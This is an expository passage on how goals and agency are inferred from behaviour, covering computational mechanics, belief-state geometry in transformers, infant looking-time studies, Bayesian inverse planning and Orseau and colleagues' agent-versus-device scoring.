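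When all requests are large, this shopkeeper refuses everyone and is indistinguishable from one that always refuses. The uniqueness theorem does not help, because it assumes that the response to every input sequence is known. Barnett and Crutchfield also show that infinitely many transducers are consistent with the statistics of a single input process and its output. An investigator therefore has to vary the requests, rather than just collect a longer record of the same ones.

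An epsilon-transducer is a device in Orseau and colleagues' sense, so it is a natural alternative to any goal-based description of the same behaviour. But the theorems assume exact probabilities that do not change over time, and they do change when an agent learns or its operator rewrites its instructions. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that most of their results extend formally to changing processes, but they are unsure how meaningful these extensions are.

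### Different observables, shorter horizons and tolerable errors

The epsilon-machine is unique only once the observer has chosen what to record. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes causal states as giving optimal predictions of the chosen observables. The cellular automaton rule 150 shows how much this choice matters. In a ring of ten cells, each cell is on at the next step if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are on now. An observer who records every cell needs a causal state for each of the 1,024 configurations, or 10 bits if all are equally likely. The rule never changes whether the number of cells that are on is odd or even, so an observer who records only this parity needs two causal states and 1 bit. Each model is the unique best one for its record, but the uniqueness theorem does not rank the two records.

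The result also depends on predicting futures of every length. A shopkeeper that repeats the cycle refuse, refuse, grant has three causal states and a complexity of 1.585 bits. Someone who only needs to predict the next decision can merge the two states that lead to a refusal, which lowers the memory to 0.918 bits without losing accuracy. But the merged state is harder to keep up to date, because after a refusal the observer must look back at the record to know whether another refusal or a grant comes next. Shalizi and Crutchfield acknowledge that causal states are optimal only "for the hardest job", predicting futures of all lengths.

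A model can use less memory if it is allowed to predict less accurately. In the golden mean process, merging the two causal states saves 0.918 bits of memory but loses 0.251 bits of accuracy per decision. The two-state model is therefore worth keeping only if one values a bit of accuracy per decision at more than about 3.7 bits of memory. Shalizi and Crutchfield describe a "prediction frontier" of models, each the smallest for its level of accuracy, that runs from a single state to the full epsilon-machine. They leave its general shape as an open problem. The probabilities of the process do not determine which model on the frontier to use, because that also depends on how much one values saving memory and avoiding errors.

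The theorem also covers only groupings of pasts, not every mechanism that could produce the data. A hidden Markov model moves between unobserved states and emits symbols. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* points out that these hidden states generally differ from the groups a predictor uses, since the past may not reveal which state the model is in. A model with three hidden states can produce a process with infinitely many causal states, so the smallest predictor may be much larger than the mechanism it predicts. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) notes that the set of causal states can be finite, fractal or continuous.

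### Levels that predict themselves

The theorem does not rank sets of observables, so choosing a level requires a further condition. One candidate is that a coarse level's future should be predictable from that level alone, without information from the fine level. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares such a level to software, whose next step depends on the values of its variables and not on the electrons in the hardware. The paper defines three forms of this self-sufficiency, which it calls closure.

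- A coarse level has informational closure if the fine past gives no more information about the coarse future than the coarse past does.
- It has causal closure if grouping the fine pasts by the coarse futures they predict gives the same states as the coarse level's own epsilon-machine.
- It has computational closure if its causal states are a coarse-graining of the fine level's causal states.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. For levels that coarse-grain each fine state as it occurs, they also prove that informational closure implies computational closure, but the converse can fail. Despite the word "causal," these conditions guarantee what would happen under intervention only if the fine description includes everything relevant. Otherwise they concern only prediction.

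An old model of gas diffusion satisfies all three conditions. It has n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, their number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities don't depend on which molecules are in the chamber. With 40 molecules, the fine description has about 1.1 trillion states, while the count has only 41 and predicts future counts just as well.

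Several levels can be closed at once because the test applies to each grouping separately. If the next fine state depends only on the current one, a grouping passes when, for any two groups, every fine state in the first has the same probability of moving to the second. The same condition applies to moves that stay within a group. The finest description always passes because each of its groups has one member. A description with a single state also passes because there is nothing to predict.

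Rosas and colleagues find more informative levels in between for a walker on a network of tightly linked communities. Suppose there are two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20. We can record the walker's node (one of 80), its community (one of five), or only whether that community is small or large. All three levels are closed, because the chance of moving to another community depends only on the current community, and the chance of moving to a community of a given size depends only on the current size. Closure therefore can't be used to decide which of these levels is the right one.

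Some apparent ties are duplicates, which Rosas and colleagues remove by comparing epsilon-machines. If a system contains two exact copies of one process, each copy is closed, but both have the same epsilon-machine and so count as one computation. A component of pure noise is also closed, but its epsilon-machine has a single state, like that of a constant. The network's nested levels generally remain distinct after this comparison. Rosas and colleagues use the resulting hierarchy to describe which computations occur at which level and do not try to choose a best level.

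In the three-state shop, "in service" is a closed level, even though it hides every decision about discounts. If the machine broke down after 10% of grants and 2% of refusals, the level would no longer be closed, because knowing the last decision would help predict a breakdown. Closure therefore tests whether a coarse description leaves out something that affects its own future, but it cannot detect the loss of a distinction that matters only to a goal.

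### Belief states inside transformers

These ideas also yield predictions about the internal activations of neural networks. The best predictor of a hidden Markov model's output keeps a belief state, a probability for each hidden state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each symbol. For instance, if each of three hidden states produces its own symbol 85% of the time and each of the other two symbols 7.5% of the time, an observer who starts with equal probabilities assigns them probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075 after one symbol. Any belief about three hidden states can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For some processes, an ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal when plotted this way.

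Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, tested whether trained networks contain this shape. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next symbol of such processes. They recorded the residual stream, the running vector of activations to which each layer adds its output, at every position of every input. One of the processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and a fractal set of beliefs. A linear projection of the final activations onto two dimensions closely matched the predicted fractal, and the match was closer when prediction error was lower.

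*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains why next-symbol training might lead to such a shape. Each context fixes a vector that determines the probability of any future, so contexts with nearby vectors must give similar probabilities for what follows. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses the Mess3 test to study scale, with sequences of ten symbols and the process's two parameters set to 0.85 and 0.05. The optimal predictor must compute a belief after zero to nine symbols. The paper starts from the earlier results, including a weaker match at some checkpoints in the middle of training.

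Those networks were small and learned one artificial process. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) instead gives existing language models sequences from hidden Markov models in the prompt. Across the models and processes studied, a linear map could recover the belief state from the residual stream, and interventions on that representation affected next-token predictions. The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in this evidence. The processes were chosen for their low entropy and distinctive belief geometry, and linear regression can appear to find structure that a network does not encode. Next-token probabilities are also a linear function of the belief state, so the interventions may have worked only through the part of the representation that encodes those probabilities, and not through beliefs about the more distant future.

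*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to interacting agents, where the relevant theory is that of epsilon-transducers. The experimenters specify the process and calculate its belief geometry and dimension exactly, so they do not have to guess from behaviour what an ideal predictor should represent. They then check whether the network represents that geometry and dimension.

If these results carry over to ordinary text, they support the idea that a network has something like beliefs, but those beliefs would be about the process that produced the text. In a transcript from the shop, one hidden state could be a shopkeeper that wants profit and another a shopkeeper that wants to please. A network that assigns probability 0.9 to the profit-seeker has a belief about a character's goal, which it could hold without sharing the goal.

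### What a utility function adds

An epsilon-machine gives the probabilities of outcomes but does not rank them by value. Someone betting on the golden mean process needs both. If each correctly named symbol scores one point, naming 1 every time scores 2/3 of a point per symbol on average, which is the best possible result and requires no memory. If a correct 0 scores three points instead, the best rule is to name 0 after a 1 and 1 after a 0. This rule averages 1.33 points per symbol, compared with 1 point for always naming 0, and it needs both causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield likewise remark that one can easily construct tasks whose best rule of behaviour does not use causal states at all.

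The same gap appears when the process is the behaviour of the system under study. The shopkeeper that never grants two discounts in a row grants one half the time after a refusal and never after a grant. Under the soft-optimal rule, an agent with infinite β behaves this way if it values both actions equally after a refusal and prefers to refuse after a grant. It might want profit and expect a second refusal in a row to lose it as much future business as a discount costs. Or it might be indifferent to money and dislike granting twice in a row. Both utility functions give the same two causal states with the same transition probabilities, so evidence about the epsilon-machine cannot favour one over the other.

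## How people infer goals from behaviour

People often infer someone's goal after watching them move for a few seconds. They can do so because they assume that agents reach their goals by efficient means, an assumption that isn't built into an epsilon-machine. Infants seem to make this assumption before they can talk. Cognitive scientists have formalised it as inverse planning, a method for finding the goal that would make a rational planner act as the observed agent did.

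### Infants and the jumping circle

Infants cannot say what they expect, so experimenters measure how long infants look at an event. They repeat one event until the infant loses interest, which psychologists call habituation, and then show two different events. If infants look longer at one of the two, it presumably surprised them more.

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues applied this method to 12-month-olds in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). The infants watched a small circle repeatedly approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle. The experimenters then took the rectangle away. In one test the small circle made the same jump over nothing, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. Infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times and the straight path was new. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*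 (1998), Csibra and Gergely report the same expectation in 9-month-olds. They also found similar results after removing every cue that the circle was alive or an agent, such as moving by itself.

They explain these results by what they call the teleological stance, in which an infant relates an action, a goal state and the physical constraints. Gergely and Csibra's *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) says the infant relates them through the principle of rational action, the assumption that actions bring about goal states by the most efficient means available. Any two of the three then give information about the third. For instance, Wagner and Carey's *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events* (2005) describes a later experiment in which an object jumped while passing behind a screen, and infants inferred that the screen hid a barrier.

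The teleological stance does not require attributing beliefs or desires to the agent. Csibra and Gergely compare two answers to why the chicken crossed the road: "to get to the other side" and "it wanted to be on the other side". The first refers only to a future state of the world, while the second adds a mental state that existed before the action. They think infants start with the first kind of explanation and later extend it to the second, because the first fails when someone pretends or acts on a false belief. The claim that a system behaves as if it optimised something is closer to the first kind of explanation.

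### Reaching hands and rival explanations

In a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward, described in Kiraly (2003), 6- and 9-month-olds watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two objects, a bear or a ball. The grasps fit two goals equally well, getting that particular object or getting whatever stood on that side. Woodward then switched the objects' positions while the infants could not see them. Both age groups looked longer when the hand went to the old place and grasped the new object than when it followed the old object to its new place.

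Even 3-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for objects themselves, can learn whether an agent's goal is an object or a place. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023), infants who saw an agent reach for the same object wherever it was took the object to be the goal. Those who saw an agent reach to the same place whatever was there took the place to be the goal. The infants did not make these inferences when the agent's movements were passive.

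Infants' looking times can be explained without assuming that they infer goals. An infant might simply associate the hand with the bear and notice the new pairing. *What do infants understand of others' action?* (2014) argues that "action understanding" covers a mixture of association and prediction mechanisms. Infants may also look longer at something only because it looks new. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), a pre-registered meta-analysis of 76 published and unpublished studies, concluded that both perceptual and conceptual novelty affect looking. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments in which the two predict opposite results. The jumping circle experiment partly does this, since infants looked longer at the familiar movement, but a jump with no rectangle under it was also a new sight.

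Researchers also disagree about how much experience of acting infants need before they expect other people's actions to be goal-directed. Liu and Almeida note in *Knowing before doing* (2022) that infants too young to reach come to expect efficient, goal-directed reaching after practice with "sticky mittens", which pick up toys on contact. They also note that under some conditions infants show these expectations without practice. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff point out in *Exploring infant action processing* (2026) that even where practice helps, it may do so by giving infants more information about causes and frequencies.

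There is a similar dispute about imitation. In a 2002 experiment, 14-month-olds copied an adult's unusual action only if no external constraint could explain it. The experimenters concluded that the infants understood rational action, but Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues propose perceptual distraction as another possible explanation in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*.

### Inferring value from effort

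An observer can know an agent's goals without knowing which one the agent prefers. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants can infer this preference from the agent's effort. In the first experiment, 24 infants watched an animated character jump a low barrier to reach one target but refuse to jump a medium one. To reach a second target, the character jumped the medium barrier but refused to jump a high one.

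If R is the value of a target and C the cost of a jump, an agent that maximises R − C, and gets nothing if it stays put, behaves this way only if

C(low) ≤ R(first) ≤ C(medium) ≤ R(second) ≤ C(high).

The second target must therefore be worth at least as much as the first. In the test, the character stood on level ground at an equal distance from both targets and chose one. Infants looked for 28.4 seconds on average when the character chose the first target and 21.8 seconds when it chose the second, as if the first choice surprised them more.

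Two further experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and with gaps in the floor.

| What the character had to cross | Infants | Looking time, less valued target chosen (s) | Looking time, more valued target chosen (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 | 21.8 |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 | 27.1 |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 | 17.5 |

The character reached both targets equally often and spent equally long doing so, which rules out frequency and duration as explanations. Movement height cannot explain the result with gaps, and path length cannot explain the result with ramps. Infants could still have used a different visual cue in each experiment, but a single notion of effort explains all three. Liu and colleagues also compared computational models and found that only a model with abstract costs and rewards accounted for both these results and several earlier ones. The average difference across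 all 80 infants was 0.42 standard deviations, so the experiments support claims about infants as a group much better than claims about any one infant.

### Turning a planner around

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, made the efficiency assumption precise enough to predict how strongly adults favour each possible goal. Their model begins with a planner that moves around a grid. Every step has a cost proportional to its length, and the costs stop once the agent reaches its goal. The planner chooses by the soft-optimal rule, with the expected utility of a move equal to minus the expected cost of reaching the goal after making it. Bayes' rule then runs the planner in reverse:

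P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

In a small example, an agent moves one square at a time through a room three squares wide and five high. A wall fills the middle column except for the top and bottom squares. The agent starts in the left column, one square above the bottom. Goal A is the top right corner and goal B is the bottom right corner. Going north around the wall takes 5 steps to reach A and 9 to reach B, while going south takes 7 to reach A and 3 to reach B.

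To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the planner compares the shortest remaining routes, with β = 0.5. Then

P(north | A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × 2)) = 0.731,

P(north | B) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.5 × 6)) = 0.047.

If both goals were equally likely beforehand, one step north raises the probability of A to 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.047) = 0.94.

The observer can now predict the next step by averaging over the goals. From the new square, another step north has probability 0.88 under A and 0.12 under B, so the predicted probability is 0.94 × 0.88 + 0.06 × 0.12 = 0.83.

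If someone blocks the passage at the bottom, the agent has to go north to reach either goal. A step south would waste two steps whichever goal it had, so a step north has probability 0.731 under either goal, and observing it leaves the odds even. The same step north is therefore evidence for A only in the room where a shorter route to B was open.

### Four models and three experiments

Baker and colleagues compared four models of how people might interpret a path. The models differ in their assumptions about goals, as we can see if the agent in the open room steps north and then back south.

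- The fixed-goal model assumes that the agent keeps one goal until it reaches it. It treats the step back as a mistake by one goal or the other, and still gives A a probability of 0.68.
- The changing-goal model allows the goal to change after any action, with probability γ. If γ is 0.25 and a change means drawing one of the two goals at random, the probability of A is 0.40.
- The heuristic looks only at the latest movement, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1. It gives A a probability of 0.12.
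- The subgoal model allows the agent to visit another place on the way to its final goal, so the agent may have gone north to visit the square there before heading for B.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched circles move through mazes with three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged which goal the circle was pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the same circle would take from a new starting point. The table gives the average correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements, cross-validated to guard against overfitting.

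| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic did nearly as well as the changing-goal model in the first experiment because on most trials the latest movement pointed to the same goal as the whole path. The exceptions were mazes with a gap in the wall. If a circle had gone around the wall instead of through the gap, and its latest movements fit goals A and B equally well, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The heuristic's ratings for the two goals were almost equal because they didn't take the earlier detour into account.

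The third experiment required people to apply a goal to a new situation. If a circle took large detours through the same square from several starting points, people expected it to pass through that square again. The changing-goal model explained each detour as a separate change of goal, which gave no basis for predicting another. The subgoal model could explain all the detours with one extra destination. Because enough subgoals can reproduce any path exactly, the model gives subgoals a lower prior probability, but consistent detours can outweigh it.

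The fitted value of β depended on which goals the model allowed. In the first experiment, it was 0.5 for the fixed-goal model and 2 for the changing-goal model for the same paths. The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as noise. A low β can therefore mean that the agent is unreliable, or that the analyst left out the goal the agent was pursuing.

These correlations are strong evidence about how people interpret simple movements, at least for small groups of participants in simple mazes, but they are not evidence that the circles had goals. The experimenters planned each path by choosing a destination and a route. A goal such as "reach A" predicts the circle's movement well, but that doesn't settle whether the goal belongs to the circle or to the experimenter who drew the path, and the participants did not have to consider this.

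### Mistaken beliefs

The soft-optimal rule treats each mistake as independent of the others. Real planners also make persistent mistakes, such as overlooking a passage, and these can look like deliberately pursuing another goal.

Suppose the agent in the open room takes three steps north. If the observer assumes that the agent knows the room, the probability that it wants B falls to 0.0025. But an agent that wanted B and believed the bottom passage was closed would also go north, with probability 0.731 at each step. If the observer gives this false belief a 10% prior probability, regardless of the agent's goal, the probability that the agent wants B after three steps is 0.064, about 25 times as high. Showing the agent the passage and letting it start again would separate "wants A" from "wants B but doesn't know about the passage" much better than observing more steps north.

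Baker and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the agent knew its surroundings. They proposed extending the method to infer beliefs and goals jointly, using planners that see only part of their environment, but noted that optimal planning of this kind is computationally intractable and would need approximations. Liu and colleagues left open whether infants take account of the mental effort of planning. A planner that saves effort by not searching for the best route will take detours unrelated to its goal.

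Goals can also refer to other agents. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to several agents to model how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another's attempt to climb a hill or open a box. An observer who considered only goals about places would have to explain a helper's movements by a series of destinations that kept changing with the other agent's plans.

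### Seeing goals where there may be none

People apply this procedure even to things that do not plan. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, which goes back to an animation published in 1944 by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. Viewers described its moving triangles and circle as characters who chased, fought, feared and escaped one another. Later work found that even simpler patterns of motion can give an impression of goals.

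Words can have the same effect. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, credited it with understanding and empathy because of superficial cues in its replies. Fluent language models create such impressions more strongly, and Freire and colleagues suggest that people may form them even when they know they are talking to a computer.

One proposed explanation is that evolution favoured false alarms over misses. If overlooking a predator is 100 times as harmful as fleeing from a bush that moved in the wind, fleeing is the better choice whenever the probability of a predator is above 1 in 101. A strong tendency to treat things as agents would then be useful even if most of those responses were mistaken. The explanation is speculative, but the arithmetic shows why such a response is poor evidence that an agent is probably there.

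Inverse planning does not correct this tendency, because every hypothesis it compares is a goal. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list, so even if they all fit badly, the least bad one comes out ahead. Suppose the thing moving around the open room is a toy that chooses north or south by tossing a coin, and it goes north and then south. At β = 0.5, these moves have probability 0.087 under goal A and 0.042 under goal B, so the fixed-goal model assigns probability 0.68 to goal A. The coin predicts the moves better than either goal, with probability 0.25, but the observer never finds this out because the coin was not among the hypotheses.

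Fitting β to the moves also hides the problem. The value that makes these two moves most probable is 0 under both goals, and at β = 0 an agent moves at random whichever goal it has. The observer would then describe the toy as an agent whose goal has no effect on what it does.

Baker and colleagues told participants in their experiments that the circles were members of an intelligent alien species, so participants did not have to infer whether the circles were agents. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people often must infer this in ordinary life, and they proposed a model with a further level that chooses between intentional and other explanations of a movement. Such a model needs at least one hypothesis without a goal, such as that the moving object is a device, to which the observer can assign some probability.

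## Scoring a system as an agent or as a device

Baker and colleagues proposed a further level of inference to decide whether a moving object has a goal at all. *Agents and Devices*, by Orseau and colleagues, develops a version of this idea. An observer records a system's inputs and actions, then compares how well the actions are predicted by a range of goals and by a range of rules that mention no goal. The observer uses this comparison to calculate the probability that the system is an agent. Orseau and colleagues call this probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

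### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

A mixture is a weighted average of the predictions of many models. The device mixture M_d averages over rules d that map inputs to outputs, and the agent mixture M_g averages over utility functions u:

M_d = Σ w_d × P(actions | inputs, device d),

M_g = Σ w_u × P(actions | inputs, agent with utility function u).

The weights w_d and w_u are prior probabilities, and each set sums to 1. The observer gives each mixture a prior of one half, so Bayes' rule yields

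P(agent | record) = ½M_g / (½M_g + ½M_d) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons.

A device in this grid reacts to two things, the kind of cell in front of it and its own last action. There are six kinds of cell and four actions, so it can face 24 contexts. "Turn right when there is a wall ahead" is one possible rule. In each context the device has some probability of taking each action, and the observer averages over all possible probabilities equally. If the system has been in a context n times and took the four actions n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, those actions have probability

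3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n + 3)!.

The first action in a new context therefore has probability 1/4. If the system keeps repeating that action, the probability of the next repetition rises to 2/5, then to 1/2, and so on towards 1.

An agent in this grid has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons, each with a prior of 1/4. For every cell, a planner finds the actions that lead to the balloon soonest. The agent takes one of these best actions with probability 1 − ε, split equally if there are several, and one of the remaining actions with probability ε.

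The observer does not know ε. Choosing the value that fits best after seeing the record would flatter the agent, so the observer averages over all values from 0 to 1. For a record with h best actions and m others, the average is

∫ (1 − ε)^h × ε^m dε = h! × m! / (h + m + 1)!.

Ten best actions out of ten have probability 1/11, and nine out of ten have probability 1/110. If each cell has one best action and three others, the single mistake could have been any of those three, which lowers the second probability to 1/330.

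This averaging includes values of ε near 1, which describe an agent that almost always avoids the best action. As a result, a system that consistently flees a balloon can score better than chance as a seeker of that balloon.

### Results in the gridworld

Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigns to the recorded actions. This is a code length in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so lower is better. The odds in the last column follow from the difference between the two scores.

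| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, over 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Switches from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, about 700 trillion to 1 |
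| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

The table gives no odds for wall-following because the posterior printed in the paper does not match these two scores.

The slow route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, yet it gives higher odds of agency than the direct route to the magenta balloon. The probability measures the strength of the evidence for a goal, not how competently the system pursues it. A long, clumsy route to a distant balloon can provide more of that evidence than a short, perfect one.

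The random walk shows that comparing only two hypotheses can mislead. The comparison gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, although no rule connects its actions to its inputs. Giving each of the four actions a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, better than either mixture. If chance were a third hypothesis with an equal prior, its posterior would be about 95%.

### Agents that change their minds

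A system that heads for one balloon and then turns towards another looks bad at seeking either. Orseau and colleagues allowed for this with a switching prior. After step t, the agent keeps its goal with probability t/(t + 1), and otherwise draws a goal at random. Switches therefore become less likely over time.

This prior adds little to the score of an agent that never switches goals. The probabilities of keeping the goal over T steps multiply to 1/(T + 1), which adds about 4.1 to the score after 60 steps. A switch after step 20 adds ln 21 for the switch and ln 4 for the choice of goal, or 4.4 in total. Guessing at random adds 1.39 per step, so a switch soon lowers the total score if the new goal predicts the following actions well. Switching goals would not lower the score of a system that changed direction every other step.

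In the experiment, the model of an agent that could not switch targets scored 92.14, far worse than the device model's 64.49. This put the odds at about a trillion to one in favor of a device. Allowing switches lowered the agent model's score to 30.30 on the same movements, making it the better description. The switching model gave a high probability to the green balloon as the new target only after the triangle had entered the middle corridor, because until then the same steps could have led to other balloons.

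### What the verdict depends on

The agent mixture contains only four goals, so stating a goal takes only 2 bits. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that someone watching the wall-following triangle might say it wants to avoid walls, but that goal was not on the list. The experiment therefore shows that a simple rule predicts wall-following better than four irrelevant goals do, but not that it predicts better than every goal would. A longer list could include wall avoidance, but each goal would then have a smaller prior.

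The device is also at a disadvantage because it has less information than the agent. Its input covers only one cell ahead, while the agent's planner has the whole map and the triangle's position on it. At a bend on the way to the magenta balloon, the planner predicts the turn, but the device has to learn it as a new response. A device that also received the direction of the balloon would predict many of the same turns without planning a route.

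The priors can decide the result even when the information is identical. Suppose the triangle moves right ten times along an empty corridor towards the red balloon, with the other balloons behind it. The agent mixture gives these moves probability 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44, and the device mixture gives them 1/286, so the odds are 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent. After 100 such moves the odds are about 440 to 1, even though a puck sliding across ice would move the same way.

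The advantage comes from how the observer models errors. A goal has one error rate, while a device has a separate probability for each of the four actions. If the observer instead considers four rules for this context ("always go right", "always go left" and so on), each with a single error rate, the device mixture also comes to 1/44 and the scores tie. These figures follow from the formulas, but Orseau and colleagues did not test this case.

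Finally, the score does not count the planner that the agent description relies on. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, which can play at a high level by reacting to the board, without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numerical weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. But the short description predicts a move only if the observer has a planner that can find good moves, and the observer must build or borrow one.

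### Universal and speed-sensitive priors

One way to avoid hand-picking the device rules is to include every computable device, giving a device of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ). This weighting is a version of Solomonoff's prior, which *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes as the probability that a universal machine prints a given string when its input comes from fair coin tosses.

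The device mixture then includes a copy of every agent, longer by at most the c bits of an interpreter. Each copy has at least 2^(−c) times the weight of the original goal, so

M_d ≥ 2^(−c) × M_g,

and the odds for an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the record. In the gridworld there is no such limit, because none of the devices can plan a route. The limit is weak in practice if the interpreter is long, but it means that most of the evidence in a very long record cannot count towards agency.

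A speed prior removes this fixed limit by penalizing computing time as well as length. In the version by Filan and colleagues, a program p that takes t steps to produce the record has weight 2^(−|p|)/t, where |p| is the program's length in bits. Doubling the running time therefore lowers the weight as much as adding one bit to the program. A device that planned by trying every sequence of 30 moves would have to try 4³⁰, or 2⁶⁰, sequences, which adds a penalty of at least 60 bits. More efficient planning reduces the penalty, but every calculation the device makes still adds to it.

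The agent mixture has no penalty for the computation needed to find the best actions, since the observer does that separately. Orseau and colleagues warn that almost everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on a goal's length, from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). This correction is rough because a short goal, such as "win at Go", can take an enormous amount of planning. It may also fail to help devices relative to agents. Filan and colleagues show that the original speed prior, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, weights programs by roughly 2^(−2|p|)/t, so it already doubles the penalty on a device's length. Penalizing both descriptions for their computing time would address the problem more directly.

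Speed priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's prior, but still impractical. Filan and colleagues prove that neither their version nor Schmidhuber's can be computed in polynomial time.

### The thermostat

Dennett regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact toward which one can take the intentional stance. One can describe it as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

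An invented example shows that a small change in the device model can reverse the result. A thermostat gets ten cold readings and ten warm ones, and it heats after every cold reading and never after a warm one. The observer considers three possible goals: a room near the setting, a room as hot as possible and a room as cold as possible. The agent mixture gives the record a probability of 1/3 × 1/21 = 1/63, since the other two goals add almost nothing. If the device model has one error rate for cold readings and another for warm ones, it gives the record a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121, which favours the agent by 1.9 to 1. If the observer instead compares the four possible on-off rules and gives each a single error rate, the device mixture gives a probability of 1/42, which favours the device by 1.5 to 1. (The correct rule and its exact opposite, with an error rate near 1, contribute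 equally to that figure.) A longer record of the same behaviour would favour the agent more strongly in the first comparison but leave the odds in the second unchanged.

The philosopher Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a reason to treat animals differently from thermostats. An animal may seek food in many ways, triggered by different sensory inputs, and a physiological description is unlikely to show what these have in common, whereas the goal of getting food does. One simple mechanism accounts for all of a thermostat's behaviour, so adding a goal explains little more.

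Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Their reason is that an existing thermostat would not change its behaviour if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, whereas the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the change. They use a causal definition of agency, which does not compare code lengths.

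### Small behaviour spaces and lucky fits

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to identifying agents by compression. The first is that some decisions are too simple to compress. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, its whole policy takes about one bit to state, and stating a goal instead would not be shorter.

The mixtures confirm this. Suppose the system faces the same choice repeatedly and the observer considers two goals, reaching the left side and reaching the right. If it goes left a times and right b times, both mixtures give

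a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!,

so the odds stay even whatever the system does. More data of this kind cannot help. The observer needs situations in which the two descriptions predict different actions, for example by moving whatever the system might be trying to reach.

The second objection is that compression depends only on what a system does, so a system that happens to behave optimally may count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. It is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The rock may be an easy case for the mixtures, since "stays where it is" is also a short description. A ball rolling down a winding channel is a harder case. If the channel happens to follow the shortest route to the magenta balloon, the goal predicts every bend, while a device that sees one cell ahead must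 learn each bend separately. Moving the balloon would reveal the mistake, because the ball would still follow the channel.

A later theorem shows that the problem is more general. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), one of whom helped create the agent-device test, prove that every deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and believed environment. They construct this combination by supposing the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently destroy its chance of success. Being optimal for some goal therefore does not distinguish agents from other deterministic systems.

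McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge for the Bayesian approach. It does not refute the mixtures, because a goal scores well in them only if it had a reasonable prior before the observer saw the behaviour. But the prior over goals and beliefs then has to exclude such contrived explanations. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework cannot rank one permissible attribution above another.

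### Beyond small grids

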